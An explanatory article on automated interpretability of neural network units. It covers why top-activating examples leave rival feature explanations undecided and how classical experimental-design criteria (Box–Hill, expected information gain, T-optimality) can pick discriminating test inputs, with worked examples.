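# Choosing inputs that tell competing explanations of a neural network's units apart

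## Units, automated explanations and what top-activating examples leave undecided

Automated interpretability uses one AI model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another respond to. It is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from what happens inside it. Large networks have too many parts for people to inspect one by one, so researchers collect the inputs on which a part responds most strongly and ask a language model what those inputs have in common. The practice is now routine. Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts the results, lets users search across 50 million such parts.

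Several descriptions often fit the same strong responses. If a unit in an image network responds to photographs of dogs and cats, it may detect pets, mammals or fur, and more photographs of dogs and cats will not show which. A photograph of a bear might help, because a bear is a furry mammal but not a pet. Chemists with two candidate mechanisms for a reaction, and neuroscientists with two models of a cell, look for an experiment where the two predict different results. People who study neural networks have begun to do the same.

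### Units, activations and features

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through successive layers, each of which computes a list of numbers. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number there for a given input. Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so a neuron in a language model has one activation per token. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, use "unit" for any part of a network that yields a single number for each input. A neuron is a unit, and so is a direction, meaning a weighted sum of many neurons' activations.

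Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual account is the superposition hypothesis, summarised in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and each neuron takes part in many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network designed to undo the overlap. Its encoder converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list. Each entry in the list is an SAE feature and corresponds to one direction in the model's activity. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) worked with SAEs of up to 262,000 features, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time. They found SAE features markedly easier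 to explain than neurons, which is the main reason most current work explains features rather than neurons.

### How a pipeline writes and scores an explanation

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI, introduced the method and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model that was already small and old by then.

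1. Run a large body of text through the model and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4, in the role of explainer, the five excerpts with the highest activations, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give GPT-4, now in the role of simulator, only the description and some further excerpts, and have it predict the activation on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between predicted and true activations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means no linear relation.

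A neuron is inactive on most text, so a random sample of excerpts may contain almost no activity to predict. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, that the OpenAI team therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the work that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons had one that scored at least 0.8.

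Simulation, which predicts a number for every token, is expensive, so Paulo and colleagues used yes-or-no questions instead. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and several excerpts and picks out the excerpts on which the feature fires. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the model judges whether the feature fires on those tokens. With a 70-billion-parameter open model as judge and 100 excerpts per feature, they put the cost of scoring 100,000 features at $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings of the explanations. Typical scores are decent but not high. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing.

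Methods from late 2026 keep this basic procedure but sample more widely. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the explainer up to ten top-activating examples plus five from each quartile of the non-zero activations. It has two different models test each other's descriptions and adds some harder inactive texts (close negatives) to the evaluation. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) samples documents from bins across the whole activation range, including inactive documents, and has a model guess each document's bin.

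The way a pipeline cuts and marks its test items can reveal the correct answers, so its scores need careful interpretation. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The activating excerpts were 17 tokens long, and 91.3% of them had the peak activation on the middle token. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanation. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, so the 0.979 is somewhat uncertain, but a cruder rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, still reached 0.969. There is little evidence that the language models exploited the cue, since they rarely followed it in the few items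 where it disagreed with the correct answer. Even so, a high score is weak support for any particular explanation when the test can be passed without one.

### Explanations as rival predictions

A simulator uses an explanation as a rule for predicting activations. Oikarinen and colleagues describe an explanation as a human-understandable approximation of the function from input to activation. Two explanations of the same unit are rivals if they give the same predictions for the inputs tested so far but different predictions for some other input. A discriminating input is one for which they predict clearly different activations.

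EleutherAI, an open-source research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose every top-activating text for it contains "don't stop".

| Explanation | "don't stop" | "won't stop" | "bus stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "stop" | active | active | active |
| "Stop" after "don't" or "won't" | active | active | inactive |
| "Stop" after "don't" only | active | inactive | inactive |

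Bayesian statistics gives a way to update the probability of each explanation after a test. The prior is an explanation's probability before the test, and the likelihood is the probability it assigns to the observed activation. Multiplying the two for each explanation and rescaling the products to add up to one gives the posterior, the explanation's probability after the test. Suppose the three explanations in the table have priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each has a 10% chance of a wrong prediction on any one text. Ten active texts with "don't stop" multiply all three priors by the same number, so the posterior equals the prior and the texts don't help to choose between the explanations. One text with "bus stop" on which the feature does not activate multiplies the priors by 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, which gives posteriors of 0.10, 0.54 and 0.36 after rescaling.

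When the data fit competing explanations equally well, the choice between them depends on the prior, which for an automated explanation is in effect whatever the explainer model tends to write. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reports that Neuronpedia's older method labelled one feature "citation numbers". A newer method also lists the token immediately after each activation peak. These tokens were all the digit 8, and the label became "say 8". Both labels fit the top-activating texts, but they imply different activations on a citation without an 8 and on an 8 outside a citation.

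Labels are also coarse, so one label may cover several competing explanations. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 SAE features that experts had labelled by hand and found only 235 distinct labels. The experts had labelled 101 of the features "plural nouns". Their notes on those features mention algebra, scientific writing or a position in the sentence, so they had noticed differences that the label omits. McCann argues, without measuring it, that machine-written labels are likely to be at least as bad.

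### Selecting on the response

Top-activating examples are much like the ten "don't stop" texts. A pipeline picks them because the unit fired on them, so they include no input on which it stayed silent, and they can't rule out any explanation broad enough to cover them all. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and an imaginary neuron that fires only on pets. "Pet" and "animal" both describe all three active pictures, so both have perfect recall, which is the share of active inputs that an explanation covers. Precision is the share of inputs matching an explanation that also activate the unit. It is 1 for "pet" and 0.5 for "animal", and computing it requires the pictures of the bear, the monkey and the flamingo.

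(The make-up of a top set does carry some evidence about breadth. If a unit fired equally on every "stop", a large corpus ought to put a few bus stops among the top texts, and their absence counts against the broad explanation. But this is a shaky inference. The unit may ignore bus stops, or it may fire on them slightly less, or the corpus may be short of buses.)

A unit's top-activating examples can mislead because they depend on the corpus they come from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in an early language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 in the final layer asked about the meaning of songs. With the model unchanged, the neuron's top sentences from Wikipedia reported historical events and opened with a date, while those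 from novels described characters pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

To see how common this was, they took 624,712 sentences from four corpora and had pairs of annotators look for a pattern in sets of ten. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether it held top-activating or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of neurons' top-activating sentences, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. Across the corpora, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The annotators also saw top-activating sentences for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of neurons that nobody would expect to represent a concept. Both found a pattern in 27 of those 33 sets, about the same rate as for neurons.

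Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this largely by geometry. Each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, and sentences that lie close together resemble one another in topic, length, punctuation and grammar. The sentences farthest along almost any direction within one corpus therefore belong to some cluster of similar sentences, and people mistake the cluster's theme for the neuron's meaning. Human eagerness to see patterns added to the effect, since some annotators found almost three times as many patterns per set as others.

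The study covers only a few neurons in one model, and only BERT's whole-sentence representations, so its percentages are weak evidence about today's SAE features. It also found some directions along which the frequency of particular words rose or fell steadily in all four corpora, so not every apparent meaning was an illusion. Mixed corpora have since become common. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, makes the illusion less likely, but concedes that it could still arise for a neuron whose strongest activations all come from one kind of text.

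### The rest of the activation range

In most of the BERT comparisons, the ten strongest sentences from one corpus all activated the neuron more than the ten strongest from the other. Part of the puzzle, then, is that a unit can respond to different things at different strengths, and the top examples cover only a small part of that range. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured what share of a channel's total effect came from the images that activated it most. Channels are the image-network counterpart of neurons. They set each channel of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much the classifier's accuracy and loss changed for every image in a validation set of 50,000.

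| Images with the highest activation | Average share of the channel's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.258% |
| Top 100 | 1.52% |
| Top 2% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 77.5% |

One well-known explanation method uses 15 top-activating images, and another uses 100. Each of the top 15 has between eight and nine times the effect of an average image, but together they make up only 0.03% of the set. The remaining images may look different. Channel 136, for example, responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. An explainer that sees only the top 15 images will write something about winter sports, because those images give no evidence of the response to dog-like animals.

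These figures do not carry over directly to SAE features. A feature is already at zero on nearly every input, and setting it to zero there changes nothing, so all of its effect comes from the inputs that activate it. A similar gap does appear among those inputs, though. Paulo and colleagues tested explanations of more than 500 features, each on 100 activating texts, ten from every tenth of the activation range, and 100 inactive ones. Explanations written from top examples were concise and specific and rarely matched inactive texts, but they missed many of the weaker activations. Sampling from the whole range gave better scores on average but sometimes produced labels too broad to be useful. Overly broad explanations had already appeared in the original OpenAI project, where the contribution notes of Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with being the first to notice them and with discovering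 a "don't stop" neuron.

### Look-alike texts that fail to activate

Even a label that fits every example, strong or weak, may also describe texts that don't activate the unit. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short activating texts, ten of them from among the strongest activations, and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts of the same kind. A feature's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that activate it.

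The test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but among the 1,347 whose explanations had scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the look-alike texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. For these features, the top-activating examples fit both the obvious explanation ("harmful requests", say) and a narrower one, such as "some harmful requests, by a rule that nobody has identified". One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" does not fire where a narrower one such as "algebra" does.

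Tian and colleagues checked whether the generated texts resembled the activating examples by asking human raters who did not know where each text came from. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the activating examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts, and found one of the 62 failures unrelated. This is reassuring, but the check was small and at least one author helped with the rating.

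A more serious limit is coverage. The study kept only features that fired at least 15 times in two million tokens and still fired on shortened excerpts, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled. This excludes rare features and those that depend on long context, which could easily be less sensitive. Average sensitivity also fell with SAE size, from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million.

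### What top-activating examples are good for

Top-activating examples are still a reasonable place to start. They are cheap to use, since Paulo and colleagues estimate that explaining a million features costs about $200 once the activations are on file. They are also natural text of the kind the model processes in practice, so an explanation that fits them at least concerns something that actually happens. For a sparse feature there is hardly an alternative, because it may fire on fewer than one text in 10,000, and an explainer that saw only random texts would have nothing to describe. Weak activations are also a poorer guide. EleutherAI found that they tend to be less closely related to the concept the feature seems to capture, especially in smaller SAEs.

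The high average sensitivity in the Gemma study supports the same conclusion. For most of the features that passed the filter, a language model that had seen 15 activating examples could write new ones that also activated the feature, so the examples had given it a roughly correct idea of what the feature responds to. Such examples therefore supply a good first hypothesis. The OpenAI team already treated explanations as first hypotheses in 2023. They had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples to its own explanations, ran these through the network and revised the explanations based on the activations. OpenAI reported that the scores went up.

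## Choosing experiments that separate rival models: the classical criteria

In the 1960s, chemists studying a reaction often had several rate laws that fitted their measurements. A rate law is a formula for how fast a reaction runs at given concentrations and temperatures, and each candidate corresponds to a different idea of what the molecules do. Under a first-order law, the speed is proportional to the amount of starting material left, and under a second-order law, to the square of that amount. Over a narrow range of conditions, the two laws can give similar curves. Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, distinguished finding the right mechanism from the more usual task of estimating a process's output over a range of conditions, and the best experiments for one task are not generally the best for the other.

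Between 1956 and 1975, statisticians proposed several rules for choosing the next experiment. Each rule scores an experiment by how much the rival models' predictions of its result differ. The rules differ mostly in how they handle noise and models whose parameters can still be adjusted.

### The largest gap between predictions

Hunter and Reiner published the simplest rule in 1965. After each measurement, the experimenter refits both models and takes the next measurement at the input x where their predictions are farthest apart. In the notation of *Robust Discrimination Designs*, the next x is the one that maximises

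[η₁(x) − η₂(x)]²

where η₁(x) and η₂(x) are the two models' predictions with their current best-fitting parameters.

*Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) works through an example with two fully known models. The first predicts a response of x, and the second predicts x/(1+x), which stays close to x when x is small and then levels off. The experimenter can set x anywhere from 0.02 to 1, and every measurement has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The gap between the predictions is x²/(1+x). At x = 1 the predictions are 1 and 0.5, a gap of 0.5, while at x = 0.05 they are 0.05 and 0.0476, a gap of 0.0024.

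The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence turns such a gap into an amount of evidence. If p₁(y) and p₂(y) are the probabilities that two models give to a result y, the KL divergence of model 2 from model 1 is

KL(1‖2) = the average of log [p₁(y)/p₂(y)] over the results that model 1 would produce.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average amount by which one trial raises the log odds of model 1 over model 2 when model 1 is true. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an increase of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, the divergence is Δ²/(2σ²).

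- At x = 1, a trial yields 0.5²/(2 × 0.3²) = 0.25/0.18 = 1.39 nats.
- At x = 0.05, it yields 0.00238²/0.18 = 0.00003 nats, some 44,000 times less.

Nee and colleagues also calculated that an experimenter would need eight trials at x = 1, but 332,510 at x = 0.05, for a 95% chance of ending up at least 95% sure of the true model. In simulated experiments of eight trials each, putting all eight at x = 1 gave a correct and confident answer 97.2% of the time. The rate fell to 43.6% when they spread the trials uniformly over the range, and to 7.8% when they spread them uniformly on a logarithmic scale, which puts most trials where the two models nearly coincide.

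The best input here is the strongest one the experimenter may use, so strong inputs can be good tests. Top-activating examples fail to separate explanations when the explanations make the same predictions about them, however strong the examples are. The best input depends on the pair of models. For example, x/(1+x) and x/(0.5+x) both level off at 1. Their predictions are farthest apart at about x = 0.7, where the gap is 0.17, and at x = 100 the gap is below 0.005.

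Sometimes the input that discriminates between two models also requires many observations. Cochran (1972), in *Experiments for Non-Linear Functions*, describes an attempt by Chambers and Cox to distinguish the probit and logit curves, two similar S-shaped models of how the share of subjects killed rises with the dose of a poison. Their plan put most of the observations at a dose expected to kill more than 99.6% of the subjects. Because survivors would be rare, the experimenter would need a very large sample.

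### Entropy and expected information gain

The largest-gap rule takes no account of how probable each model is, and with more than two models it needs some way of combining the gaps. A more general answer already existed. In 1956 Lindley proposed a measure of the information in an experiment, meant for cases where the object is to gain knowledge about the world and not to reach a decision. It starts from Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the candidate models have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

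H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one model has probability 1 and highest when all are equally likely. Base-2 logarithms give entropy in bits, so two equally likely models have an entropy of 1 bit (0.69 nats) and three have 1.58 bits.

A result changes the probabilities and therefore the entropy. Nobody knows the result in advance, so the expected information gain (EIG) averages over the possible results:

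EIG(x) = H(before) − Σ p(y|x) H(after seeing y)

Here p(y|x) is the overall probability of result y at input x, which is the average of the models' predictions weighted by each model's current probability. For a continuous measurement, the sum over y becomes an integral.

*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) lists several equivalent readings of this quantity. One of them, the mutual information between the result and the model, is usually easier to compute:

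EIG(x) = H(result) − Σ pᵢ H(result if model i is true)

The first term is the experimenter's uncertainty about the result. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the experimenter knew the right model, which is the noise. When the noise is the same everywhere, the second term is constant and the best experiment is the one whose result is hardest to predict. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) gives the established name for this method, maximum entropy sampling. When the noise varies, subtracting the second term can change which experiment is best. If every explanation makes the same vague prediction about a text, the result is very uncertain but the EIG is zero.

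For the line and the saturating curve, with equal prior probabilities, a trial at x = 1 has an EIG of about 0.26 nats, much lower than the KL divergence of 1.39 nats. The EIG is the expected reduction in uncertainty about which model is right, so it cannot exceed the initial uncertainty of 0.69 nats. The KL divergence measures the expected change in log odds, which has no upper limit.

### The Box–Hill criterion

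Box and Hill adopted the same aim as Lindley, the largest expected fall in entropy, but the integral was hard to compute in 1967. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, explain that they maximised an upper bound on it instead:

D(x) = Σ pᵢpⱼ [KL(i‖j) + KL(j‖i)], summed over all pairs of models

Each pair of models contributes to D its KL divergence in both directions, weighted by the product of the two models' probabilities. For the line and the curve at x = 1, D is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.39 + 1.39) = 0.694 nats. The true EIG is 0.26 nats, and the total uncertainty is 0.693 nats, so D slightly exceeds the most information any experiment could provide. D is useful for ranking experiments but not for estimating how much information an experiment will provide.

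D also allows for uncertain predictions. Cochran notes that one might at first look for the largest difference between two predictions, but that the precision of those predictions matters as well. If vᵢ is the noise variance plus the variance of model i's own prediction, ŷᵢ, the criterion for two models is

D = ½ p₁p₂ { (v₁ − v₂)²/(v₁v₂) + (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)² (1/v₁ + 1/v₂) }

A wide gap between two shaky predictions therefore counts for less than the same gap between two firm ones.

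One of Box and Hill's simulated examples, which Cochran reproduces, has four candidate rate laws, from first to fourth order, and two factors that the experimenter can adjust. The second-order law is the true one, but after four preliminary runs on a grid its probability was 43%, against 50% for the third-order law. Applying the criterion then gave the same settings for two runs in a row, which raised the second-order law's probability to 56% and then 86%. Two more runs at other settings, for a total of eight, raised it to 97% and then to 100% after rounding.

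The criterion did less well when several models were correct at once. Box and Hill tested it on a set of models that were all generalisations of the simplest one, so all of them could fit data generated by it. After 15 runs the probabilities were moving towards the simplest model. Cochran reports that Siddik later used many more runs and found that the simplest model's probability rose to between 0.85 and 0.95, then fluctuated erratically. No input can separate models that predict the same thing everywhere. A set of automated explanations could easily contain such a pair, because a language model can word the same idea in two ways.

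Meeter and colleagues raised two further objections. D is an upper bound, and maximising it does not guarantee a high value of the quantity it bounds. D can also favour an experiment that sharply separates two models the data have already nearly ruled out, because a huge KL divergence can outweigh a tiny probability.

Meeter and colleagues then compared Box–Hill with a rule by the statistician Herman Chernoff, which assumes that the current favourite is true and picks the experiments that would best exclude whichever rival is hardest to exclude. Chernoff's rule is close to optimal when the experimenter can take a great many observations, but early on the favourite may well be wrong. In one simulated task, finding the odd coin among three, Chernoff's rule needed 201 flips on average and Box–Hill 140. A modified Chernoff rule that always flipped the coin of the runner-up hypothesis needed 115.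 Box–Hill was also consistently better at telling an exponential curve from polynomials. They suggest that Box–Hill does well because it doesn't commit to a single strategy until one hypothesis is clearly ahead.

In another version of the coin task, the odd coin landed heads 45% of the time and the others 50%. The two rules make identical choices in this version, so the baseline was flipping randomly chosen coins.

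| Number of coins | Average flips, chosen by the rule | Average flips, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,518 | 2,695 |
| 6 | 2,713 | 8,896 |
| 12 | 6,060 | 24,206 |

Choosing which coin to flip, instead of picking one at random, reduced the number of flips needed by a factor of less than two when there were few hypotheses and by a factor of four when there were many. With many hypotheses, most random picks are coins that are no longer serious candidates.

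### Rivals that can adjust: T-optimality

So far the saturating curve has been exactly x/(1+x). In practice its height would be unknown, so the model would be Vx/(1+x), where V is a free parameter. Repeated trials only at x = 1 then could not distinguish the two models, because with V = 2 the curve passes through the same point as the straight line.

Atkinson and Fedorov dealt with this problem in 1975 with the T-optimality criterion. As *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization* (2022) explains, the experimenter fixes one model, lets the other fit it as closely as possible, and looks for the experiments where a difference remains. A design is a set of inputs xᵢ, each with a share wᵢ of the trials, and the best design maximises

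T = the minimum over θ₂ of Σ wᵢ [η₁(xᵢ) − η₂(xᵢ, θ₂)]²

where θ₂ stands for the free parameters of the second model.

With the line y = x as the fixed model and V free, the optimal design for inputs up to 1 puts one third of the trials at x = 1 and two thirds at x = 1/3. The best-fitting V is then 16/9. At x = 1 the line predicts 1 and the curve 8/9, and at x = 1/3 the line predicts 3/9 and the curve 4/9. The curve misses by 1/9 at both points, in opposite directions, so any change in V that reduced one error would increase the other. T is therefore (1/9)², or 0.0123. Dividing by 2σ² gives 0.069 nats per trial, about one twentieth of the 1.39 nats available when V was fixed.

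Verbal explanations can also be loose enough to fit different results. If a unit doesn't fire on "won't", that counts less against "mostly fires on negative contractions" than against "fires on negative contractions". A single test will rarely settle what a word like "mostly" means, so testing the explanation takes several inputs, chosen so that no single reading of it fits all the results.

T-optimality requires someone to choose which model to fix and at what parameter values. *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) points out that this choice is often unclear, and discusses versions that treat the models symmetrically. The squared difference also suits only normally distributed errors. KL-optimality, a later variant, uses the same idea but measures the remaining difference by KL divergence, so it can handle other kinds of noise.

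### A worked example: the "can't" feature

The same arithmetic applies to explanations written in words, provided that each one predicts whether a feature will fire. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *SAGE*, a system in which language-model agents write and run their own test texts. Neuronpedia had labeled feature 24625 in Qwen3-4b, a small open language model, as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". The feature fired on "can't" but had zero activation on "won't" and "don't". Han and colleagues redescribed it as a detector for the suffix of "can't".

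A third explanation, invented here for illustration, is that the feature responds to any statement of inability. All three fit a set of top-activating texts full of "can't".

| Text | Negative contractions | Suffix of "can't" | Any statement of inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't go" | active | active | active |
| "I won't go" | active | inactive | inactive |
| "I am unable to go" | inactive | inactive | active |

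Let each explanation start with a probability of one third and be wrong on 5% of texts, so that "active" means a 95% chance of firing and "inactive" a 5% chance. With only two possible results, the EIG is the uncertainty about whether the feature will fire, minus the uncertainty that would remain under a known explanation. The entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability q is

h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂ (1−q)

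Under each of the three explanations, the chance of firing is either 0.95 or 0.05. Since h is 0.286 bits for both, the amount to subtract is always 0.286 bits.

For the input "I can't go", all three explanations assign firing a probability of 0.95, so the overall probability is also 0.95 and the uncertainty about the result is h(0.95) = 0.286 bits. The EIG is 0.286 − 0.286 = 0.

For **"I won't go"**, the overall chance of firing is (0.95 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 = 0.35, and h(0.35) = 0.934 bits. The EIG is 0.934 − 0.286 = 0.65 bits. "I am unable to go" has the same EIG at this stage because it also separates one explanation from the other two.

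Lindley's original form gives the same answer. The starting entropy is 1.585 bits. If the feature fires on "won't", the probability of the contraction explanation rises to 90% and the entropy falls to 0.549 bits, a gain of 1.036. If it doesn't fire, the entropy falls only to 1.146, a gain of 0.439. The average gain, weighted by the probabilities of the two results, is 0.35 × 1.036 + 0.65 × 0.439 = 0.65 bits.

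Suppose that the feature stays silent, as the real one did. Multiplying each prior by the probability of silence under that explanation gives weights in the ratio 0.05 : 0.95 : 0.95. Dividing by their sum, 1.95, gives probabilities of 2.6% for the contraction explanation and 48.7% for each of the others. These new probabilities change how useful the next text would be for telling the explanations apart.

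| Next text | Overall chance of firing | Uncertainty about the result | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another "won't" | 0.026 × 0.95 + 0.974 × 0.05 = 0.073 | 0.377 bits | 0.09 bits |
| "I am unable to go" | 0.487 × 0.95 + 0.513 × 0.05 = 0.488 | 1.000 bits | 0.71 bits |

If the feature is silent again on "I am unable to go", the weights become 0.026 × 0.95, 0.487 × 0.95 and 0.487 × 0.05, or 0.024, 0.463 and 0.024. After rescaling, the "can't" explanation has a probability of about 90%, and the other two have just under 5% each.

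The 0.09 bits for another "won't" apply to a new sentence containing that word. Repeating "I won't go" would teach nothing, because a network normally gives the same activation every time it reads the same text. The figure also assumes that the explanations' errors on the old and new sentences are independent, which may not be true. If the feature ignores "won't" for a reason particular to that word, every sentence containing it will mislead in the same way, which is another reason to move on to a different kind of text.

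The error rate matters even more. The detection tests described earlier typically have accuracies of about 0.75, and their errors come from both faulty explanations and mistakes by the language model applying them. If each explanation were wrong on 25% of texts instead of 5%, the first "won't" sentence would provide 0.17 bits of information instead of 0.65, and the experimenter would need several times as many texts to reach the same confidence.

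Language models can supply the probabilities that such a calculation needs. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) applies the yes-or-no formula to the game 20 Questions. A language model proposes possible answers that fit the dialogue so far and estimates the chance of a "yes" to a question under each. The formula then gives the question's EIG from these estimates. After training with EIG as part of the reward, a model with 7 billion parameters more than doubled its success rate. The hypotheses in this work are names of animals and plants, and it is easier to judge whether the answer to a question is "yes" for a named animal or plant than to judge whether a feature's description applies to a text.

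### When the criteria agree

Guo (2026), in *MECHVAR*, showed that the Box–Hill score has a much simpler form in one common case. Suppose that each model i predicts a number mᵢ(x) and that all the models have the same normally distributed noise with variance σ². The KL divergence between models i and j is then (mᵢ − mⱼ)²/2σ² in either direction. Putting this into the Box–Hill formula gives the sum over pairs of pᵢpⱼ(mᵢ − mⱼ)², divided by σ². By a standard identity, that sum equals the variance of the predictions, weighted by the models' probabilities:

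D(x) = (1/σ²) Σ pᵢ [mᵢ(x) − m̄(x)]²

where m̄(x) is the probability-weighted average prediction. Dividing by σ² does not affect the ranking, so the rule is to choose the experiment on which the predictions vary most.

The sum over pairs is still useful because it shows which models a test mainly separates. In Guo's example, three mechanisms have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and predict responses of 0.15, 0.75 and 0.40. The weighted variance is 0.0676, and the difference between the first two mechanisms' predictions accounts for 80% of it.

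With two models, fixed parameters and equal noise, all the classical criteria select the input with the largest gap between the models' predictions. With more models, Box–Hill and EIG still rank experiments alike as long as the gaps are small compared with the noise, because EIG is then approximately half of D. They also agree when every prediction is yes or no and the explanations share an error rate, as in the "can't" example. Both then select the text for which the total probability of the explanations predicting activation is closest to one half.

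Box–Hill and EIG can disagree when the gaps between predictions are large. For example, one experiment might separate a model with a probability of 10% from all the others by 100 times the noise, while another splits the probability in half with a gap of 10 times the noise. The Box–Hill scores are 0.1 × 0.9 × 100² = 900 and 0.5 × 0.5 × 10² = 25, so the first experiment ranks higher under Box–Hill. But a gap of 10 times the noise is already enough to identify the right side with near certainty, and widening it adds almost no information. The first experiment has an EIG of 0.47 bits and the second almost 1 bit. Meeter and colleagues had noticed this weakness of Box–Hill, and it could matter for units with large activations.

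Unequal noise also makes the variance rule and the full Box–Hill formula disagree. Guo generated artificial cases with five mechanisms and ten possible experiments, and gave each prediction its own noise level. The two methods picked the same experiment 81% of the time when the noise levels varied slightly, but only 26% of the time when they varied strongly. SAE features are probably closer to the second case, since a feature is exactly zero on most texts and takes a range of values on the rest.

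### What happens when the predictions are wrong

Guo also compared how well the variance rule, EIG, random choice and a rule called confirmation-first identify the right mechanism. Confirmation-first picks the experiment where the current favourite's prediction is farthest from the average prediction of its rivals. Each simulated task had five candidate mechanisms, always including the true one, and ten possible experiments, of which up to four could be run. To make the tasks harder, a wrong mechanism often looked better at the start than it should have.

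The table gives the percentage of 1,250 tasks per condition in which each rule identified the true mechanism. The planner used an assumed noise standard deviation of 0.22 throughout. "Forecast error" is the standard deviation of random errors that Guo added to the mechanisms' predicted responses.

| Condition | Random | Confirmation-first | EIG | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forecasts and noise | 95.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
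| Forecast error 0.5 | 75.3 | 91.1 | 94.1 | 94.3 |
| Forecast error 1.0 | 50.3 | 63.8 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| Noise three times as large as assumed | 73.8 | 92.1 | 94.2 | 94.7 |

EIG and the variance rule showed no statistically reliable difference in any condition. The variance rule beat confirmation-first by about three points, a statistically reliable difference, both when forecasts were moderately wrong and when the noise was three times too large. The gap widened in a larger exploratory test with 12 mechanisms and a forecast error of 0.5, where the variance rule reached 93.6%, confirmation-first 86.0% and random choice 52.3%. Despite its name, confirmation-first selects experiments on which the favourite and its rivals disagree. A researcher who only ran tests that the favourite was expected to pass would presumably do worse.

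The most important result for testing explanations is the drop in accuracy at a forecast error of 1.0, where the most careful choice of experiments identified the mechanism in about 65% of tasks. Random choice with correct forecasts identified it in 96%. Careful selection cannot make up for bad predictions, because the experimenter uses the same predictions to choose the experiment and to interpret its result. In automated interpretability, the simulator makes these predictions, so an unreliable simulator could undo most of the benefit of a well-chosen text.

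A second test used real classifiers trained on small images of handwritten digits. Guo planted two artificial shortcuts in the data and created six mechanisms that differed in how strongly the digit and each shortcut predicted the answer. The possible experiments included flipping, scrambling or removing a shortcut, and the response was the classifier's accuracy afterwards. This test also added a score-greedy rule, which picked the experiment with the highest expected accuracy.

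| Rule | Mechanism identified after one experiment | After two |
|---|---|---|
| EIG | 93.3% | 100% |
| Variance rule | 88.7% | 100% |
| Random | 82.9% | 94.9% |
| Confirmation-first | 80.7% | 99.3% |
| Score-greedy | 62.0% | 90.7% |

Choosing experiments for a high response was worse than choosing them at random. Top-activating examples, which are also selected for a high response, have a similar problem. The comparison is loose because the digits task had seven experiments and planted mechanisms, and its response was a whole classifier's accuracy rather than one unit's activation.

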